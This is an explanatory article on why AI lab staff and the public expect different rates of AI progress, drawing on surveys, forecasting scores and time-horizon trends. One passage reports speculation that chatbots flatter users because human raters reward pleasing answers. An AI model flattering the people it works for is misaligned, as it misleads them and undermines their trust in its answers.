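# Why AI insiders and the public expect different rates of AI progress

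## What the groups disagree about, and how forecasts are judged

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), or follow it closely, usually expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Insiders may have better information, they may have persuaded one another, or the two groups may start from different assumptions about how technology changes the world. Testing these explanations requires care because insiders also disagree with each other, and because a forecast about what AI can do is easy to mistake for a forecast about the economy.

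### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who works on AI or follows it closely. Lab leaders run the companies that build the most capable models, and when they speak in public, investors and customers are listening. Their dates are among the earliest. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several from 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought human-level AI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. Lab staff often work with models the public has not yet seen, but most of them never give dates in public.

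Academic researchers publish on AI, usually without access to the labs' unreleased systems. The largest surveys find respondents through published papers, so they also include some company scientists. Economists study growth and employment and may know little about how the models work. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and few of them specialize in AI. The safety community consists of researchers and writers, some at the labs and others at small non-profits, who work on preventing disasters from advanced AI. People who think powerful AI is a century away have little reason to join it.

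The label "expert" can cover almost any mixture of these people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute with a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In one wave, the largest group of experts to answer was the 97 think-tank researchers, followed by 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Only about a fifth of those experts came from industry, so the panel's median answer cannot be taken as the view inside the labs. LEAP also puts its questions to superforecasters and the public, and reports each group separately.

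People within the same group also disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Four questions

People who argue about "AI progress" may disagree about what AI can do now, what it will be able to do by some date, how that will change the economy, or whether the change is welcome. Evidence about one of these questions is often weak evidence about the next.

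People most often talk past each other about the step from AI capability to economic effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when widely used products contain it, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. AI researchers typically forecast the first and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. The delays can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a firm around it.

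Anthropic's economic scenarios also separate what AI can do from how much people use it. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but actual use still lags.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to progress about as fast as his co-founder Amodei does, but they disagree about its effect on unemployment. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* lists Clark's predictions from May 2026, including that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. According to Insurance Business' *Is AI going to lead to 20% unemployment*, Amodei bases his unemployment forecast on the view that knowledge work would change so quickly that labor markets and governments would have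 little time to adjust. Clark does not share that forecast. Since both expect very capable systems within a few years, their dispute is mostly about how employers, workers and governments will respond, and a better test of AI's abilities would not settle it.

A survey can isolate the economic question by asking respondents to assume the same answer to the technical one. The evaluation group METR tried this in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Eight specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, assuming certain hypothetical developments had already happened. Eighteen people are too few to show how common any view is. But if two respondents disagree under the same assumption, it cannot be because one of them doubts the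 assumption.

Whether people welcome the change is a separate question. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which more than 7,300 US adults, on the whole, expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. Their overall sentiment was 42 out of 100, on the negative side. The same person can also have both hopes and fears about AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI and 64% feared job losses, so at least 12% had both this hope and this fear.

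AI experts tend to be far more optimistic about AI than the public. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed several large surveys in which the difference in optimism was like "night and day". But optimism about AI doesn't show how fast someone expects progress to be. Many in the safety community, for example, expect very fast progress and dread it.

### Dates, medians and yardsticks

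Much of the argument is about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues list some based on economically valuable tasks, others on the abilities of a well-educated adult, and others on automating AI research itself. Even similar wordings can produce very different dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from how each question makes people think rather than from their beliefs about AI.

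A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI at 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2045, and leaves the remaining 25% for later dates or never. The median forecast is 2033, because the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Forecasters like the median partly because it can allow for "never", while an average date can't be calculated if some of the probability has no date.

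The median also doesn't show how a forecaster spreads probability across the years. Another forecaster could share the 2033 median but put 40% on the years before 2028, and the two would want very different preparations. Public statements are worse, because people often describe some other part of their distribution without saying so. When Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", he was describing the early end of his. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current methods, has said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". He added that the distribution has a long tail, and someone who hears only the first part will think he is more optimistic than he is.

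A group also has a median, the middle answer among its members. This median can hide both each member's own uncertainty and disagreement between members. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to each.

For shorter-range questions, forecasters need a measurable outcome, such as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. One of the best-known benchmarks is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. Once most scores are near the maximum, the test is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to distinguish a good model from a better one. Test questions may also leak into the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization.

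METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring the length of tasks instead of the share of right answers. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time that people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people five hours. The AI may finish such a task in minutes, but it is not reliable at them, since it fails at half.

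According to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached nearly five hours. At that pace, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, or 21 months. More recent data suggested faster growth.

People who accept the same measurement can use it for different purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's organizers asked panelists in 2026 to forecast the horizon itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in the safety community, uses the horizon as an input to a model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model used coding horizons to estimate the computing power needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company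 would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two forecasters could agree on every horizon measured so far and still disagree by years about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she puts at 70% will happen. Accuracy is how close each forecast came to the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

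If seven out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the other three. The total is 2.10, so the average is 0.21. A forecaster who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25 on every event, whether or not it happens.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
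| 50% on each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% on each | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% on each | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% on the seven, 0% on the three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third forecaster was right that most of the events would happen, but was so overconfident that he scored no better than the one who gave every event 50%. A formula explains the first three rows. If someone gives every event the same probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the events happen, the average score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The second term is the penalty for bad calibration. It is zero for the forecaster who said 70%, because seven of the ten events happened. That forecaster still scores 0.21, the value of the first term, because he gave the same probability to the events that happened and those that did not. A forecaster can get below 0.21 only by giving higher probabilities to the events that will happen than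 to those that will not.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise, so the only fair comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5 on one leaderboard in October 2025. Superforecasters scored better there, but that doesn't mean either would beat 0.21 on the ten events above.

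### Why a few surprises prove little

Suppose that a forecaster gives some AI breakthrough a 10% chance by a certain date, and it happens. That looks like a blunder, but a well-calibrated forecaster should see one in ten such events come true. The surprise does count for something. If a rival had said 60%, the outcome was six times as likely on the rival's view, and an onlooker should shift some trust accordingly. It cannot show that the first forecaster's 10% forecasts generally come true too often, because that is a claim about many forecasts. (An event that someone had put at one in a million would be another matter.)

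Even ten forecasts reveal little about how well calibrated a forecaster is. If ten independent events each really have a 70% chance, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore look overconfident fairly often by chance.

AI questions are even harder to learn from because they are seldom independent. Whether models pass a mathematics benchmark, pass a coding benchmark and reach a certain time horizon by the same December all depends heavily on how fast the underlying models improved that year. In the extreme case, one common cause decides ten such milestones, each with a 20% chance, so either all of them happen or none do, and the ten results provide only as much evidence as one. A forecaster who correctly puts each at 20% will get a very good average score of 0.04 in the four years out of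 five when none happen, and a very poor 0.64 in the year when all ten do.

Questions that are only partly correlated also provide much less evidence than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones. Adding forecasters does not help much, because they all face the same events.

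This limits what even the best records can show. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so not all 38 questions were about AI, and the AI questions all covered the same three years of unusually fast progress. The longest-range AI forecasts, on which the groups differ most, have not been scored yet.

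## How far apart the groups are

Two projects have measured in detail how much the expectations of insiders and the public differ. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and a large sample of US adults in August 2026, and LEAP has been running since June 2025. Few of LEAP's experts work at a leading lab, and their expectations are very different from those of Anthropic's staff.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

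Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. A Korean summary of their work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the methods. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults through an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and income. Anthropic polled staff from every department and did not weight their answers. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, so the adults' figures for 2030 come from the other half.

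Weighting cannot add people missing from the sample, such as adults who don't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results for that question. Including them would lower the share of adults who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

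The discovery question was one of eight about capability. The researchers asked when AI would be able to do tasks ranging from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company would use it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today and differed mostly about the future.

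| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Majority view of US unemployment in 2030 | about 8% or less | above 12% |
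| Growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The figures on people's own work and on unemployment cover US workers rather than all adults, and the figure on time saved covers adults who use AI at work.

The question about a Nobel-level discovery is the best measure of how fast people expect AI to progress, because the task is the same for everyone. When people answer the questions about their own work, they are judging different jobs. Repair, production and transport workers expected AI to be able to take over the least of their work, and people in technology, business and finance expected more. A plumber and a programmer could agree about what every future AI model will be able to do and still give very different answers. Some of the difference between 28% and 75% therefore comes from people's jobs. Anthropic's staff also think AI is especially likely to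 take over the kind of work they do. Their median forecast was that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

The groups already differ on how much time AI saves today. Staff and the public may agree on which tasks AI can do, but staff are more than twice as likely to report that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter. The researchers used Anthropic's economic model to calculate a growth rate for 2030 from each person's answers. Beliefs about time saved contributed more than any other belief to the difference between 5.4% and 17.1%.

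*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) points out that an economy growing 17.1% a year would double about every four and a half years. The public's figure of 5.4% is also high, at about two and a half times the US growth rate of 2.2% in 2025. In the middle scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet the economy grows at only twice its normal rate. The implied rates depend heavily on Anthropic's model, though, because an estimate of how much time AI saves on a task is not a forecast of national growth. Economists who forecast growth directly usually give much lower figures.

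People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Each extra ten percentage points of their work went with about the same rise in expected unemployment among Anthropic staff as among other respondents. The researchers conclude that the two groups probably don't have different theories of the labor market. That may be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who tend to give high numbers will do so on both questions. The result does count against the idea that Anthropic staff expect rapid automation because they think it will be painless. Most of them predicted unemployment above 12%, when the rate at the time was 4.2%.

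Anthropic surveyed its own employees about the technology it sells. People who expect little from AI are less likely to take a job there, and some employees may not want to tell their employer that its product will disappoint. Anthropic says the answers are not the company's own forecasts. Staff at other labs may think differently.

Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September with 7,613 adults. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the implied growth rate barely changed, at 5.6%, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change. The public seems to be moving toward the staff's view, though the gap is still very large.

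### LEAP's experts and the public

LEAP usually asks respondents for a median forecast of something measurable, and often also for the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The organizers looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They recruited 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, for a total of 339. Only 20 of them, about 6%, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and many explained their forecasts in writing.

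Most of the 60 superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, and the organizers weighted them to match the US population. Even after this weighting, people who willingly fill in long forecasting surveys may follow AI news more closely than other people of the same age and income. If so, LEAP probably understates the gap between experts and the public. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress, so careless answers probably don't explain the public's lower forecasts.

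In 2025, the public forecast large changes on three measures of AI progress, but smaller ones than experts did. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The public's median was 50%. Models have since passed both figures. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, and the public expected 12%.

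The public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes one question on which the public expected faster progress. Respondents predicted when there would first be three companies each worth at least $10 billion and with at most five full-time employees. The public's median was 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033. Perhaps people who know less about AI find it easier to imagine a tiny, very valuable company than a score on a mathematics benchmark.

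The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal, even though their medians differ. If you picked one expert and one member of the American public at random, the expert would predict faster progress only 16% more often than chance.

Experts can disagree with each other more than the typical expert disagrees with the typical member of the public. For example, LEAP asked what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least half and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less, a gap of at least 40 points. The median expert said 25% and the median member of the public said 15%, a gap of 10 points.

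Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. If variation means variance, as it usually does, then getting every expert to agree on a central forecast would narrow the overall spread by only about 30%, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the variance. The experts would still be very unsure about that forecast.

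A person's profession explains little of the disagreement. LEAP's organizers compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on each question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. This does not fit the common belief that economists are skeptical about AI and people in industry are enthusiastic. But the panel included only 20 people from the leading companies, too few to show whether staff at those companies differ from the other experts.

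### How forecasts changed by 2026

In its eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The question used a scale devised by the political forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

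The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months, while the public fell further behind both. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest outcome changed from that of credit cards in 2025 to that of electricity in 2026.

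Most forecasters changed their minds very little over nine months of rapid progress in AI. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast of AI's impact, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, using a stricter success rate of 80%. When the survey opened, the best AI model succeeded 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. Respondents predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 and the year a model would reach eight hours.

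| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 2½ to 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The horizon has to double about 1.4 times to go from 3 hours to 8, and the public expected that to take ten or eleven years.

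The three groups almost agreed about the end of 2026. They all expected the horizon to at least double in a little over eight months, and it had already reached three hours by the time the survey closed. If respondents had extended that expected pace beyond 2026, all three median dates for reaching eight hours would have fallen in 2027. But every group's answers imply that progress would slow down, slightly for superforecasters, a lot for experts and almost to a halt for the public. Some respondents may have had a particular obstacle in mind, but it seems more likely that many estimated the December horizon and the date for reaching eight hours separately and never compared their answers.

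Superforecasters predicted faster progress than experts did on the eight-hour task, although in 2025 they had expected slightly less progress than experts overall. Few superforecasters specialize in AI, so specialization alone cannot explain why experts expect more progress than the public.

### Lab leaders and other experts

Respondents to the eighth survey also forecast when AGI would arrive, under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Respondents then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The experts'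 median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The year 2050 does not account for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the answers to the two questions gives a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person.

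Lab leaders expect something similar decades earlier. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. But even the end of that range, 2035, is earlier than the year by which the median LEAP expert gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's definition, which requires AGI to be on sale, affordable and widely acknowledged. Each of those conditions could add some delay, but together they are unlikely to add 20 years.

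The forecasts for jobs are also far apart. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. Most Anthropic staff expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, in line with Amodei's warning of 10% to 20%. The staff answered about a year later, after AI had improved a good deal, so the two surveys aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a report that "insiders" expect mass unemployment and a report that "experts" expect slower job growth would both accurately describe the views of people who know a lot about AI.

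### How the wording moves the answers

The surveys report different kinds of numbers, and some make disagreements look larger than others do. For example, 39% of the public and 91% of staff expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but comparing shares of people can exaggerate how much their beliefs differ. Suppose people say "by 2030" whenever they think a discovery by then is more likely than not. Suppose also that their probability estimates follow a bell curve in each group, averaging 47% among the public and 63% among staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both. About 38% of the public and 90% of staff would then say "by 2030", so a 16-point difference between the average estimates would look like a 52-point difference. The real averages may well be further apart, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone.

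Asking for a year can also produce a different timeline from asking for a probability. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the dates 2047 and 2116, some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of arriving, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. A consistent forecaster's answers would imply the same dates either way, but the respondents who gave probabilities implied later ones. Someone asked for a year starts by imagining that the milestone happens, but someone asked for the chance within ten years can easily start from a chance of zero. Comparing a lab leader's date with a probability from a survey is therefore risky, even if both use the same definition of AGI.

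The information given with a question can also affect forecasts. LEAP told respondents that generative AI was assisting with 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a paper whose later estimate was about 4%. Anyone who forecast by multiplying the current figure would have started from about half the later estimate. The error affected both experts and the public, so it probably matters more for the level of their forecasts than for the difference between them.

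LEAP's question about the overall speed of progress had a more serious problem. The organizers described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that doesn't transform society. The third is in between. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

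The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. However, panelists were predicting what share of the panel would choose that scenario, which can differ from its probability. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but equally sure that a quarter of her colleagues will call it rapid, should answer 25% even though she thinks rapid progress has no chance. Another panelist might see a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. He should also answer 25%. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The uncorrected version still circulates, and people who quote it are reporting a probability that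 panelists were not asked to give.

The 2026 AGI question asked for a probability, but it was still about what the panel would come to believe. If an expert thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 but that most of her colleagues will take another five years to accept that it has, she should answer 2040. LEAP uses this kind of question because nobody can otherwise say when a vague milestone has been reached, but the answers mix forecasts about AI with forecasts about experts.

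### Hopes and fears

The Pew surveys that Eileen Yam discussed with Wiblin covered more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and found that the experts were more optimistic. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts. 51% of experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

The public is worried about AI, but most people don't dismiss it as hype. Only 21% thought people were making a bigger deal of AI than it really is, while 36% thought they were making too little of it and another 36% thought they had it about right. Many Americans seem to find AI both important and unwelcome. Experts also have a rather distorted idea of how often other people interact with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans do so several times a day or more, but only 27% of US adults said they did. The experts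 may be counting AI that people use without noticing, such as the systems that decide what appears in social media feeds.

People have not become more positive about AI as more of them have used it. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about it, and concern among young adults is rising (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey in spring 2026 found the same divide in expectations for the next 20 years. 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The groups were especially far apart on whether AI would help people make difficult decisions. 58% of experts thought people would get better at this, compared with 37% of the public, and a slightly larger share of the public thought people would get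 worse. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

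## The view that insiders see progress before others do

Many insiders believe they expect faster progress because they have already seen more of it. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Sacher and colleagues lean towards this explanation of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. They think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, and they cite a companion study of work inside Anthropic to explain the staff's expectations.

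If this view is right, insiders have two advantages. They use better models on the tasks that AI does best, and they track how fast the models are improving.

### Who uses which models

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team and later directed AI at Tesla, wrote about a "growing gap in understanding" of what AI can do. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes his post. Some people judge AI by the silly mistakes and invented facts they saw when they tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode. Others use the latest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. They run the models inside Codex or Claude Code, programs that let an AI edit files, run commands and test its own work, and have watched a model spend an hour restructuring a whole codebase on its own. Karpathy thinks both groups describe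 their own experience correctly but are talking past each other.

The weaker products are not always easy to recognize. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people assume. Most people would expect an AI they can speak with to be the company's best. When users asked voice mode for the date its knowledge ended, it answered April 2024.

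An old impression quickly becomes a bad guide. METR's time horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, according to figures cited by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. At four months per doubling, someone whose impression of AI is a year old is thinking of a model with an eighth of the current horizon. If the impression is two years old, the fraction is one sixty-fourth. The same arithmetic shows what early access is worth. A lab employee who starts using a model four months before its release sees a horizon twice as long as anyone outside does. (The horizon covers mostly software tasks, so none of this applies to, say, advice about a recipe.)

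Even people who followed AI closely could fall behind. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy telling people who knew AI mainly through ChatGPT that "you really had to look again" as of December 2025. Karpathy had kept asking the newest models for more and could not remember the last time he had corrected one.

Anthropic's staff are at the far end of this range. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

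Few other workers see anything like this. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that 57% of respondents used AI for personal purposes but only about a fifth used it for work, and that use at work rises sharply with education and income. So most of the public has tried AI, but mostly as a chatbot at home.

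Outdated chatbots can explain at most part of the public's low expectations. If they were the whole explanation, the public should also rate today's AI much lower than insiders do, but Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups largely agree about what AI can already do. Similarly, in Anthropic's survey of late 2025, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought so even for service and support, the lowest-rated task.

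A list of tasks is a coarse test, however, because two people can agree that AI can write software when one is thinking of a short script and the other of a week of work. Anthropic's staff also report much larger time savings than other AI users, as would be expected if Karpathy is right, though they may misjudge how much time they save.

### Why coding and mathematics improve faster

Labs improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This requires a way to judge which attempts succeeded. For code, a program can run tests. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the answer with the known one or check each step of a formal proof. A lab can therefore run an enormous number of attempts without a person checking any of them.

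No such test exists for a good speech or good career advice. The lab can ask people to rate the answers, but ratings are slow to collect and raters may disagree. People also tend to reward what they like to hear. Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that some participants at The Curve, a conference of about 350 AI insiders in Berkeley, speculated that this is why chatbots flatter their users.

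Karpathy sums up the principle as "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". Another reason for the difference, he says, is that businesses pay a lot for help with technical work, so labs put more effort into it than into everyday conversation.

The result is what people in the field call jagged capability, where an AI may do one task brilliantly and fail at another that seems no harder. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued at The Curve that this may never go away, because some work is hard to check and some depends on unwritten background, such as which colleague will object to a plan and why. Other work involves opponents, who will look for a weakness in whatever the AI does and change their methods once they find one. Toner also thinks some tasks that look purely mental need a body. Her example was choosing an event venue, which is easier for someone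 who can walk around the room.

People who judge the same AI model by different tasks can reach different conclusions about its general ability. A programmer sees nearly the best it can do. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech sees an area where progress has been slower and is harder to notice, because there is no pass-or-fail test to show that a speech is slightly better than the last one.

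The disagreement about the future is over how far the gains in checkable work will spread. The Decoder mentions rumors in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would allow the same kind of training in every domain, but nothing concrete had come of them by the time it covered Karpathy's post. If labs find something like it, people in other fields will see the kind of progress that programmers have already seen. Otherwise, that progress will mostly be limited to programming.

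### Reading a trend

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 2% and doubles every six months. After a year it is 8%, and most people would conclude that AI can't do these problems. Eighteen months after that, it is 64%.

| Month | Score | Next score if it gains the same number of points again | Next score if it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 12 | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 18 | 16% | 24% | 32% |
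| 24 | 32% | 48% | 64% |
| 30 | 64% | 96% | 128% |

On an ordinary graph, the scores stay near the bottom for a year and a half and then rise steeply. They form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. Someone who follows the doublings predicts every score up to month 30 correctly, while someone who expects the next gain to match the last one guesses too low each time, by a growing margin.

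The 128% score in the last row is impossible, so the doubling has to stop, and the earlier scores give little indication of when. A common way to allow for this ceiling is to assume that the odds of a right answer double, rather than the score. Starting from odds of 1 to 49, or 2%, the score then reaches 14% at month 18 and about 40% at month 30. The two methods differ by only two points at month 18 but by nearly 25 points a year later, so two careful people with the same graph could make either forecast.

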